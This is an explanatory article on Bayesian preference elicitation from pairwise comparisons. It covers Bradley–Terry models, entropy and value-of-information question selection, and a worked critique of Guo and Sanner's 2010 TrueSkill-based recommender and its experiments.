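# Bayesian preference elicitation with pairwise comparisons and language models

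## How preferences are learned from comparisons

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking well-chosen questions, usually so that a computer system can recommend something or decide on their behalf. Decision analysts, market researchers and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, which is largely how to learn enough from a few answers. A letting agency with several hundred flats, for example, cannot ask a client to rate every one, because people tire of questions quickly. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that a system can usually find the best decision without a full account of the person's tastes, since some preferences concern outcomes that cannot occur in the case at hand and others would hardly change the choice.

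A Bayesian system starts from a probability distribution over the preferences a person might have, called the belief. It revises the belief after each answer and uses the revised belief to choose the next question. A common question is the pairwise comparison query, which shows two options and asks which one the person prefers. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, chose this format because comparisons take little mental effort and harder questions bring noisier answers. Since 2023 researchers have added language models, which can put questions into words and read free-text replies. The probabilistic part is older and has changed less, and consists of a utility function, a belief, a response model and a rule for picking the next question.

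### Utility as a sum over attributes

If the agency's system learned a separate value for each flat, an answer about one flat would leave it ignorant of all the others. The usual remedy is to describe every flat by its attributes, such as rent, floor area and noise, and to assume that the person attaches a weight to each. The utility of a flat, a number for how much the person values it, is then the weighted sum

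$$u(x; w) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

where $x_k$ is the flat's score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the person's weight for that attribute. This is additive multi-attribute utility. An attribute with categories, such as the heating system, gets one weight for each category, and a flat's utility includes the weight of whichever category it has.

A system has far fewer quantities to learn if it learns a weight for each attribute value instead of a utility for each item. Eight attributes with four possible values each give 32 weights but 65,536 possible items. Each weight contributes to the utility of every item that has that value, so an answer about two items also changes the system's estimates for thousands it never showed. Guo and Sanner regard this as crucial whenever the items outnumber the questions a system can reasonably ask, which is nearly always.

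Additivity is still a strong assumption. It implies that a balcony adds the same amount to a flat on a quiet courtyard as to one above a motorway. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) concede that a linear utility may be too restrictive for catalogue attributes such as a balcony. They are less concerned when the attributes are dimensions that a recommender system has learned from users' behaviour. A designer can also add a combined attribute ("balcony on a quiet street") with its own weight. The utility is then still linear in the weights, but there are more weights to learn.

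### The response model

People do not answer comparisons with perfect consistency, least of all when the two options are close. A response model gives the probability of each answer for a person with given weights. The most common choice for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A over B} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

When the two options have equal utility, the chance of choosing A is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A's utility is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The chance depends only on the difference between the utilities, so whatever the two options have in common cancels out. For example, a comparison between two flats with the same rent gives no information about how much the person minds paying rent.

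*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the older notation, each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i / (\pi_i + \pi_j)$. If utility is the logarithm of strength, this is the logistic formula above. The link to attributes is also old. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of measured variables, and the statistician estimates the weights.

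Hamilton and colleagues set out an argument for the logistic curve that I. J. Good made in 1955. Suppose a person prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1. If odds multiply along such a chain, so that the person prefers A to C with odds of 6 to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the curve of the normal distribution instead, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than its steepness. Many systems divide the utility difference by a constant, the temperature, which sets how noisy the answers are. At a temperature close to zero the person always picks the better option, and as the temperature rises the choices become closer to a coin toss.

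### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule combines the response model with the belief. If $P(w)$ is the belief before an answer (the prior), then after the person gives answer $r$ to question $q$ the belief (now the posterior) is

$$P(w \mid r, q) = \frac{P(r \mid q, w)\, P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(r \mid q, w')\, P(w')}$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the weights vary continuously. The rule multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

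A case with only two possible clients shows the whole mechanism. Flats have two attributes, quiet and central, each scored from 0 to 1. A client of type 1 has a weight of 4 on quiet and 1 on central, and a client of type 2 has the reverse. The agency starts with a 50/50 belief. It asks the client to compare flat A, which is quiet but far out, with flat B, which is central but noisy. For type 1 flat A leads by 3, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.95 chance of the answer "A"; for type 2 it trails by 3, and the chance is 0.05. If the client says "A", the belief in type 1 becomes

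$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

Averaged over the belief, the weight on quiet rises from 2.5 to 3.85 and the weight on central falls from 2.5 to 1.15. The higher weight on quiet adds 1.35 to the expected utility of every quiet flat on the agency's list, including those the client has never seen.

If the agency now offers a different quiet flat against a different central one and the person chooses the quiet one again, the probability of type 1 rises to 0.997. If they choose the central one, it returns to 0.5. It can return only because the response model allows for mistakes. Some older methods treat each answer as a hard constraint and discard every set of weights that conflicts with it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, object that a single mistaken answer can then permanently rule out the person's true preferences, whereas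 a Bayesian belief keeps some probability on every set of weights.

The tolerance depends on how accurate the underlying model is. If clients answer such questions in line with their type three times in four, but the agency assumes 95 times in 100, one answer leaves it 95% sure when it should be 75% sure. Multiplying in each answer also assumes that answers are independent once the weights are fixed. Asking about the same pair twice would violate this assumption, because the client would probably repeat the first answer, and the agency would count the repeat as new evidence.

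Real systems consider many more than two sets of weights, usually a continuous range. Their prior may come from the behaviour of earlier users, as Vendrov and colleagues suggest, or it may be uniform, as Wang and colleagues assume for simplicity. With continuous weights, the posterior under the Bradley–Terry model has no closed-form expression, as Wang and colleagues explain, so a system has to approximate it with either a large sample of weight vectors or a simpler distribution fitted to it, such as a Gaussian. Much of the engineering in this field goes into making that approximation fast enough for a person who is waiting for the next question.

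### What a question is worth in information

The belief also supplies a way of comparing questions before anyone answers them. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The agency's 50/50 belief about its client has 1 bit, and the belief after the answer "A", 0.95 against 0.05, has 0.29 bits. The answer "B" would have left the same 0.29 bits, with the two types exchanged. Whichever answer comes, then, the question removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty. This is its expected information gain, or EIG: the average fall in the entropy of the belief, with each possible answer weighted by its probability,

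$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(w) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, H(w \mid r, q)$$

The same quantity has another form, which concerns uncertainty about the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(r \mid q) - \sum_w P(w)\, H(r \mid q, w)$$

Here $H(r \mid q)$ is the predictive entropy, the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The formula subtracts from this the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the person's weights were known. The agency expects "A" and "B" with equal probability, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. If it knew the client's type, 0.29 bits of uncertainty would remain, because 5 in 100 answers differ from the one that type usually gives. The difference is again 0.71 bits. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, gives both forms and identifies them with the mutual information between the answer and the unknown quantity.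 Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

Four questions that the agency could put to its client, all starting from the 50/50 belief, show what the subtraction does.

| The two flats | Type 1 picks the first | Type 2 picks the first | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy once the type is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
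|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and remote, or noisy and central | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Slightly quieter, or slightly more central | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Identical except for the colour of the front door | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Better on both counts, or worse on both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The agency learns nothing from asking about the front door, even though it cannot predict the answer at all. Neither type cares about the colour, so both answer at random and the agency's belief does not change. Predictive entropy can be high because the agency is ignorant about the person or because the person is indecisive, and an answer reduces only the ignorance. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer ignores this difference. It is correct only when answers are free of noise, as in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding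 an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021), because the term to be subtracted from the predictive entropy is then zero for every question.

For comparisons, the form based on answers is also easier to compute. The system draws, say, a thousand weight vectors from its belief and calculates the probability that a person with each set of weights would choose A. The entropy of the average probability, minus the average of the separate entropies, estimates the EIG without computing a posterior for any hypothetical answer. This works because a comparison has only two possible answers. Rainforth and colleagues show that when there are too many answers to list, the standard method has to estimate one average inside another. For most problems, cutting the mean squared error tenfold then takes at least thirty times the computation, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. Systems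 that take their answer probabilities from a language model subtract entropies in the same way.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in 1956, building on Claude Shannon's information theory. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley's 1972 review made the measure part of a general theory of Bayesian experimental design, in which the experimenter chooses the experiment with the highest expected utility and can use information itself as the utility. The measure is still the usual objective in that field, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from the same definition.

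### What a question is worth for the decision

A letting agency, unlike Lindley's experimenter, does have a decision to reach. Ronald Howard's work of 1966, to which Guo and Sanner trace the idea, values information by the improvement it brings to a decision. For a recommendation, the expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, \max_x \mathbb{E}(u(x) \mid r, q) \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}(u(x))$$

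that is, the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now. If the agency has only flats A and B to offer, either has an expected utility of 2.5 before the question. Afterwards the agency will recommend whichever flat the client chose, with an expected utility of 3.85, so the question has an EVOI of 1.35.

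Expected value of information (EVOI) is measured in units of utility, so it can be compared directly with the effort of answering a question. In Boutilier's formulation, every question has a cost and is worth asking if its EVOI exceeds that cost. Expected information gain (EIG) is measured in bits, so it doesn't provide this rule for when to stop. The two measures can also rank questions differently because, as Vendrov and colleagues note, often only a small part of the information about a person is relevant to the recommendation.

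### Choosing one question at a time

Ideally a system would plan the whole interview, since the best first question depends on what it could ask next, but the number of possible interviews makes this hard. Twenty flats form 190 pairs, and five questions with two possible answers each can unfold in about eight trillion ways if pairs may repeat. A myopic system looks only one answer ahead. It evaluates all 190 questions, asks the best one, updates its belief and repeats, for a total of 950 evaluations over the interview. Most elicitation systems are myopic and score questions by either EIG or EVOI. Vendrov and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that the full problem requires sequential planning, but adopt myopic EVOI as the simpler and more common approach.

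Boutilier described a problem with myopic systems. If no single answer would change the recommendation, every question has an EVOI of zero, so the system has no reason to ask anything. Suppose the agency's list also includes flat C, which is fairly quiet and fairly central and scores 0.78 on both attributes. Its utility is 3.9 for either type of client. One answer to the comparison of A and B raises the expected utility of the better of those flats to 3.85 at most, so the agency would still recommend C and the EVOI is zero. Two such answers agree with probability 0.905, and the flat they favour then has an expected utility of 3.99. Averaged over all outcomes, two answers raise the expected utility of the agency's recommendation from 3.9 to 3.98. A myopic system misses this small improvement because it values one answer at a time.

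EIG does not stall in this way, because it is above zero whenever different kinds of people would answer differently. The comparison of A and B is worth 0.71 bits whether or not flat C is on the list. Myopic choice can still be worse than planning ahead, because the most informative single question may overlap with everything worth asking afterwards, while two weaker questions might have complemented each other. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), on the related problem of deciding which feature of a case to measure next, cites a proof that the greedy rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible plan under particular assumptions about the distributions, and finds that the rule performs well on many real datasets. The guarantee does not hold outside such assumptions, and *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) notes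 that the myopic methods several researchers had proposed for more general probabilistic models have no theoretical guarantees.

Some researchers plan ahead when choosing questions. Boutilier treated elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the true state, here the person's utility function, is hidden. Standard solution methods fail because utilities vary continuously, so Boutilier approximated the value of each question in advance to let the system respond quickly during the interview. Wang and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of questions more deeply than unpromising ones. The search has to update the belief for many imagined answers, which is feasible because their approximate update takes less than a second. In their computational studies, the search reduced uncertainty more than the baseline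 rules did within the same number of questions.

Another option is to do the planning once, before meeting any user. Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, in which researchers use simulated experiments to train a neural network that chooses the next question directly from the past questions and answers. This is a form of amortisation, and it addresses two difficulties that *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) still identifies in the standard procedure: the computation needed to update the posterior and the EIG after every answer, and the neglect of questions that help only later. The trained networks have outperformed greedy selection in experiments. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from planning, because the networks also avoid the errors of approximate updating, and Rainforth and colleagues report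 that researchers credit both.

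## Guo and Sanner's real-time comparison system of 2010

Early Bayesian systems for learning preferences mostly asked about gambles. A standard gamble offers a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. The value of $p$ at which the person cannot decide is their utility for the certain outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used such questions to advise women on prenatal testing. Their program began with a belief based on other women's utilities, asked about the gamble with the highest value of information, and stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a threshold. They tested it on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, in a problem with 108 outcomes. With a loose threshold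 it asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and with a strict one between 5.9 and 9.0.

Boutilier's planning approach also used gambles. In an example with seven outcomes, Chajewska and colleagues' myopic rule asked no questions, while Boutilier's planner asked a short series of them and found a better recommendation. However, the planner needed more than three hours of advance computation for a problem with only four outcomes, and it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of the value of questions were too rough.

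Gambles are also hard to answer. A typical medical gamble asks people to imagine a pill that will either cure their condition or kill them painlessly. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* mentions a postal version that failed because many patients had trouble understanding the task. In the Korean survey *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, 125 of 407 participants answered gambles inconsistently, compared with 84 on a visual rating scale. Some groups find gambles easier. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, 110 of 144 participants called them very easy, although people can still answer inconsistently when they find a question easy.

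### Five requirements

Guo and Sanner had online shops and recommender systems in mind, and they set five requirements for a practical system. It should propose each question within a few seconds and avoid uninformative ones. It should learn the value of attributes, so that one answer provides information about many items. It should ask questions that take little effort to answer, which led them to pairwise comparisons. It should cope with mistaken answers. Finally, it should scale to large catalogues by keeping the number of candidate questions it evaluates at each step from growing faster than the number of items $m$, written $O(m)$, and by concentrating on telling the best available items apart.

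Guo and Sanner checked six earlier systems against this list and credited none with meeting more than three of its five criteria. Speed and tolerance of mistakes are the hardest to combine, because exact Bayesian updating is usually too slow for a live conversation. To combine them, they heavily simplified the belief and borrowed a fast approximate update from a rating system for video game players.

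### The belief and the three answers

In their system every attribute value has its own weight, and the belief about each weight is an independent Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. A letting agency that knows nothing about a client might use a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 for the weights of "quiet street", "gas heating" and every other attribute value. With eight attributes of four values each, the belief consists of 32 means and 32 standard deviations. A Gaussian that also included the correlations between weights would need 496 more numbers.

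Guo and Sanner call independence a strong assumption. It prevents the agency from inferring that a client who wants a quiet street probably wants double glazing too. Later models with correlated utilities allow such inferences. But independence simplifies the arithmetic, because the expected utility of a flat is just the sum of the means of its attribute values. The agency can therefore find the best flat to recommend in one pass through its list.

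The client can give three answers to a comparison of items $i$ and $j$: they prefer $i$, they prefer $j$, or they are indifferent. The response model is a pair of thresholds:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} i & \text{if } u(i) - u(j) > \varepsilon \\ j & \text{if } u(j) - u(i) > \varepsilon \\ \text{indifferent} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is how far apart two items must be before the client expresses a preference, and Guo and Sanner set it to 10. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this rule has no randomness, so a client whose weights put $i$ more than 10 points ahead always chooses $i$. Guo and Sanner gave up the Bradley–Terry curve because none of its extensions to indifferent answers led directly to a closed-form update of a manageable belief. The update still adds a little noise, with standard deviation $\beta = 1$, to each weight before comparing the items.

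### Borrowing the update from TrueSkill

*TrueSkill* (2006), by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, introduced the rating system, which they built at Microsoft Research to match players of similar ability on the Xbox Live gaming service. The system estimates each player's skill from the results of team games, which is mathematically the same problem as estimating the weight of each attribute value from comparisons of whole items.

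| TrueSkill | Preference elicitation |
|---|---|
| A player's skill | The weight of an attribute value |
| A team | An item |
| The team's performance, the sum of its players' performances | The item's utility, the sum of its weights |
| A game between two teams | A comparison of two items |
| A draw | An answer of "indifferent" |

Both systems represent the calculation as a factor graph, a diagram of the unknown quantities and the rules that connect them. The weights are at the top, the two utilities, each a sum of weights, are below them, and the difference between the utilities, $d$, is at the bottom. An answer gives information about $d$, so the algorithm works down the graph to find the current belief about $d$, revises that belief, and works back up to update the weights.

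Working down is easy because sums and differences of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. Revising the belief about $d$ is harder. If the client prefers $i$, then $d$ must exceed $\varepsilon$, so the part of the bell curve below $\varepsilon$ is cut off, leaving a lopsided curve with a sharp edge. Winn explains in *A solution* that two numbers describe the belief about a single player's skill before a game, but the exact belief afterwards needs four, and the count would keep growing with every result. TrueSkill therefore replaces the cut curve with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This step, called moment matching, picks the Gaussian closest to the cut curve as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After each answer the belief has the same form as before, so the next update takes no more computation than the last.

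The whole update comes down to a few formulas. Let $\mu_d$ be the expected difference in utility in favour of the item that the client chose, and let

$$c^2 = \sum_k (\sigma_k^2 + \beta^2), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_d - \varepsilon}{c}$$

where the sum runs over all the weights on which the two items differ. TrueSkill's two correction terms for a win are then

$$V = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad W = V(V + z)$$

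where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. Each weight of the chosen item rises by $\sigma_k^2 V / c$ and each weight of the rejected item falls by $\sigma_k^2 V / c$. The variance of every weight involved shrinks:

$$\sigma_k^2 \leftarrow \sigma_k^2 \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_k^2}{c^2} W\right)$$

More surprising answers change the weights more. $V$ is 0.06 when $z$ is 2, so a strongly expected answer hardly moves the weights. It is 0.80 when $z$ is 0 and 2.37 when $z$ is −2. A weight with a large variance also moves further than one with a small variance. Moserware's *The Math Behind TrueSkill*, a plain-language guide, plots these corrections for wins and draws, and upsets produce the largest changes in both.

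In a video game, a player cannot belong to both teams, but two flats being compared can share an attribute such as gas heating. The weight for that attribute would then feed into both utilities and create a loop in the graph, and the message-passing scheme is exact only for graphs without loops. Guo and Sanner avoid this by leaving shared weights out of the update, because these weights cancel out of the difference in utility.

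Guo and Sanner's system inherits TrueSkill's additive assumption, and data from the game *Halo 2* offer a small test of it. Herbrich and colleagues found that TrueSkill predicted results slightly better than the older Elo rating system in three types of game, but slightly worse in games between two teams of four, where it got 35.2% of results wrong against Elo's 34.9%. It also did badly at picking out even matches in those games. They suggest that adding up individual skills may not fit these games, because most were capture-the-flag, in which teamwork matters. The assumption would also fail for a flat whose appeal depends on a combination of attributes.

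### One answer worked through

Suppose flat A is on a quiet street and has gas heating, while flat B is on a main road and has electric heating. Both have two bedrooms, so the weight for two bedrooms cancels. The other four weights start with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. To keep the arithmetic short, let $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both be 0.

Leaving out the bedrooms, each flat has an expected utility of 100, so the expected difference is 0. Its variance is the sum of the four variances, $4 \times 400 = 1600$, which gives $c = 40$. The client chooses flat A. With $z = 0$, the correction terms are $V = 0.798$ and $W = 0.637$. Each weight moves by

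$$\frac{400}{40} \times 0.798 = 7.98$$

so "quiet street" and "gas heating" rise to about 58, and "main road" and "electric heating" fall to about 42. The new variance of each weight is

$$400 \left(1 - \frac{400}{1600} \times 0.637\right) = 336$$

which is a standard deviation of 18.3. Flat A now has an expected utility of 116 and flat B one of 84. For every other flat on the list, a quiet street now counts for 8 points more than before and a main road for 8 points less, and the two kinds of heating have shifted by the same amounts.

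With Guo and Sanner's own settings, $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the weights move a little further, to 59.6 and 40.4, because a preference now implies a gap of more than 10 points. If the client is indifferent, the means all stay at 50 because the answer favours neither flat. The standard deviations still drop to 17.4, lower than after a choice, because indifference confines the difference between the flats to a narrow band.

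The four new bell curves leave out part of what the client said. With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ at 0, the answer "A" means that flat A is certainly better than flat B, but the updated belief gives this a probability of only 81%. The answer was about the total of four weights, so if "quiet street" is worth less than expected, "gas heating" must be worth more, or the two attributes of flat B less. A belief with independent weights cannot record such links. A Gaussian with correlations would have given 91%.

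This loss of information helps the system handle contradictory answers. Suppose the agency repeats the question and the client now chooses flat B. An exact calculation with the same settings would break down, because no set of weights fits both answers. The approximate update instead moves the weights of flat A down from 58 to 44.9 and those of flat B up from 42 to 55.1. The second answer has more effect than the first because it was more surprising, whereas the two would cancel under the Bradley–Terry model with an exact update. The result is similar with the noise that Guo and Sanner include. For a pair like this one, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so a client who truly favours flat B by 5 would almost never choose flat A under the assumed model. The system can recover from such an answer mainly because its Gaussians never rule out any set of weights.

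### Choosing the next pair

To choose a question, the system needs to estimate how much it might lose by recommending its current best item. Call that item $i^*$ and its expected utility $\mu^*$. If some other item $k$ is really better, the client loses the difference between them, and if it isn't, they lose nothing. Guo and Sanner approximate the expected loss by treating the utility of $i^*$ as if it were known to equal $\mu^*$. The utility of $k$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the expected loss then has a closed form:

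$$\widehat{EL}(k) = (\mu_k - \mu^*)\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k - \mu^*}{\sigma_k}\right) + \sigma_k\, \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k - \mu^*}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

An item can have a high expected loss because its expected utility is close to that of the best item or because the system is very unsure about it. The maximum expected loss, MEL, is the highest value among all the rivals. The system then works out the value of a question in four steps. It computes the probability of each of the three answers from the current belief about $d$, carries out the update that each answer would cause, finds the MEL after each update, and averages the results. Their EVOI is the expected fall in the MEL:

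$$\text{EVOI}(i,j) = \text{MEL} - \sum_r P(r)\, \text{MEL}_r$$

These are the standard forms of the equations. The published paper reverses the sign of the expected loss, making it negative, writes the EVOI as an increase in loss, and calculates the variance of the difference between two items by subtracting their variances instead of adding them. Anyone implementing the method from the paper needs to correct all three.

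The EVOI here also differs slightly from the usual one, which is the expected improvement in the recommendation's utility. Suppose the agency has four flats, one for each combination of street (quiet or main road) and heating (gas or electric), and the four weights start as before. The initial MEL is 11.3. The agency could compare two flats that differ in both attributes or two that differ only in the street.

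| Comparison | MEL after the answer | EVOI of Guo and Sanner | Usual EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet with gas, or main road with electric | 4.3 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Quiet with gas, or main road with gas | 10.3 | 0.9 | 11.3 |

Both measures favour the first comparison, but by very different amounts. After the second comparison, the agency knows more about the street but nothing more about the heating. The two flats on the preferred street are tied, and either might turn out to be much better than the other. The usual EVOI counts the full benefit of finding the better street. The MEL depends only on the strongest remaining rival, and the expected loss from passing over that flat is almost as large as before.

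Treating the best item's utility as known causes a bigger distortion when items have many attributes in common. Suppose two houses described by 14 attributes have the same expected utility, and every weight has a standard deviation of 20. The expected loss from choosing the wrong house is 11.3 if they differ in one attribute and 42.2 if they differ in all 14. The approximation gives 29.9 in both cases, because it includes the uncertainty about all 14 attributes of the rival house and none of the uncertainty about the recommended one. It therefore overstates the expected loss when the houses are nearly identical. The exact expectation is just as easy to compute, although Guo and Sanner adopted the approximation because they considered it too difficult. As they note when they compute the answer probabilities, the difference $d$ between the two utilities is Gaussian, so the same closed form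 applies with the mean and standard deviation of $d$.

### Asking only about the current best item

A catalogue of $m$ items contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair requires three trial updates. This is too slow for large catalogues, so Guo and Sanner propose a restricted version in which one of the two items is always the current best, which reduces the number of candidate questions to $m - 1$. They call this rule restricted informed value of information, and it is the one they recommend.

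On a catalogue of 20 items, where Guo and Sanner could still run the full search for comparison, the restriction made almost no difference. After the second question, every pair that the full search chose included the current best item. A small example suggests why. Suppose the client's present flat is on the list with a known utility of 120, and the only alternatives are flats A and B from the worked update, each with an expected utility of 100. If the agency asks the client to compare A with B, the winner's expected utility rises to 116. The present flat is still the best recommendation, but the winner is now closer to it, so the MEL rises from 4.0 to 8.5. By Guo and Sanner's measure, this question has a negative value. A comparison between flat A and the present flat has a positive value, because the client either dismisses A or reveals a better recommendation. Their measure thus tends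 to favour questions about the current best item even without the restriction.

TrueSkill chooses pairs for a different purpose, which is to estimate every player's skill and give everyone a fair game. It looks for the match most likely to end in a draw, and Herbrich and colleagues observe that such matches are also the most informative because their results are the least predictable. A letting agency that followed the same rule might ask a client to compare two equally bad flats, which would do little to help find a good one.

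### The experiments

Guo and Sanner tested the system on three catalogues. The first was synthetic and contained all 20 combinations of three attributes with two, two and five possible values. The second contained 120 real personal computers with eight attributes, and the third was the Boston Housing dataset, with 506 items and 14 attributes. They simulated the users under two conditions. In one, they drew each user's weights from a uniform distribution between 1 and 100, and in the other, from Gaussians whose means were drawn from that range. Guo and Sanner also tried correlated weights and noticed little difference in the results.

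Guo and Sanner compared seven rules for choosing the pair, all with the same belief and update. The times are for the 20-item catalogue on a desktop computer of the period.

| Rule | How it chooses the pair | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Random two | At random | 0.1 ms |
| Best and largest uncertainty | The current best item and the one with the most uncertain utility | 0.7 ms |
| Best two | The two items with the highest expected utility, without repeating a pair | 1 ms |
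| Simplified value of information | The current best item and the rival with the highest expected loss | 2 ms |
| Restricted informed | The highest EVOI among pairs that include the current best item | 1,045 ms |
| Uninformed | The highest EVOI among all pairs, with fixed answer probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 | 10,365 ms |
| Informed | The highest EVOI among all pairs | 10,427 ms |

Guo and Sanner measured the loss after each question, which is how far the utility of the recommended item fell short of the best available, as a fraction of the total possible loss. They averaged each curve over 20 trials of up to 20 questions. The rules based on value of information did best throughout. The restricted rule was among the best on all three catalogues, and its average loss fell with every additional question. The two full searches took about ten seconds per question even with 20 items, so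 Guo and Sanner did not run them on the larger catalogues. Their finding that the full search ends up choosing restricted pairs therefore comes only from the smallest and simplest catalogue.

Twenty trials is a small number for distinguishing between rules that perform similarly. The experiments compared ways of choosing questions within one system and did not test any of the six earlier systems. Guo and Sanner base their claim that their system satisfies more of the requirements than those six on their reading of the literature.

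The timings leave some doubt about whether the system can respond in real time. The full search evaluated 190 pairs in 10.4 seconds and the restricted search evaluated 19 in 1.0 second, so both took about 55 milliseconds per pair. According to Guo and Sanner, the trial updates account for most of this time even with 10,000 items, so the time per pair should not fall as the catalogue grows. At the same rate, the restricted search would take about 6.5 seconds per question for the 120 computers and 28 seconds for the 506 houses. Guo and Sanner describe it as fast enough for these two catalogues but give timings only for the smallest catalogue. The restriction is still essential, because the full search would need nearly two hours per question for the houses. A modern implementation would be much faster, since an update takes only a few dozen arithmetic operations and the original ran in Matlab,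 which is comparatively slow for this kind of code.

### How noisy the simulated users were

Guo and Sanner gave the simulated users a different response model from the one the system assumes, to test whether it would still work. A simulated user facing two items with a utility difference of $\delta$ is indifferent with probability $e^{-\beta\delta}$. (This $\beta$ is separate from the noise in the update.) Otherwise the user chooses between the items according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter $\alpha$ multiplies the difference, so a low $\alpha$ means noisy choices. Guo and Sanner set both parameters to 1, which gives the following answers.

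| Difference in utility | Chooses the better item | Indifferent | Chooses the worse item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| 2 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

These users make mistakes only when the items are within a few points of each other, which is a very small difference in this experiment. Each attribute can contribute up to 100 points, and two computers that differ in all eight attributes typically differ by about 90 points in total. Even when two items differ in only one attribute and the weights are drawn uniformly, the user picks the worse one only about 8 times in 1,000. The system probably asks about close pairs more often than random selection would, but a mistake about a close pair matters little for the recommendation.

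The experiment shows that the system works when its response model is wrong. The model assumes that people are indifferent to any gap of less than 10 points, while the simulated users are rarely indifferent to a gap of 5. But this mismatch makes the users more discerning than the system expects, which is easier to handle than the reverse. A much lower $\alpha$ would have been a harder test. At 0.05, for example, a user who was not indifferent to a 20-point gap would choose the worse item 27% of the time. Guo and Sanner say that $\alpha$ has to be fitted to a particular user or population, but they had no data to fit it to, because they tested no people. Their evidence that the system is robust to noise is therefore weak. They also rely on earlier research for the claim that comparisons are easy questions, and their experiment did not test whether people find them easy.

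### An independent rerun

In *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016) tested the restricted rule again, as a baseline for their own method. Their method keeps no probability distribution. At each step it looks for two sets of weights that fit the answers so far but disagree as much as possible, and the user compares the items that the two sets rank highest. An optimisation program finds the weights and the items together, so the method doesn't have to go through items one by one.

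Teso and colleagues used synthetic catalogues of 27 and 256 items, 20 simulated users from each of four distributions of weights, and up to 100 questions. When users cared about every attribute value, the restricted rule's recommendations were as good as those of the new method and two other Bayesian systems. When 80% of the weights were zero, so that users were indifferent to most attribute values, the new method needed fewer questions. It is designed to favour weights of zero, while a belief made up of separate Gaussians cannot represent that most attributes probably don't matter. The new method was also much faster in both cases, and all the Bayesian methods soon became impractical as the catalogue grew.

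The rerun supports Guo and Sanner's results on accuracy but adds little evidence about noise, because it used their response model and kept both parameters at 1. One of the new distributions made mistakes somewhat more likely. It drew weights from a Gaussian with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8, which put the utilities closer together, so a user comparing two items that differ in one attribute would choose the worse one 2 or 3 times in 100.

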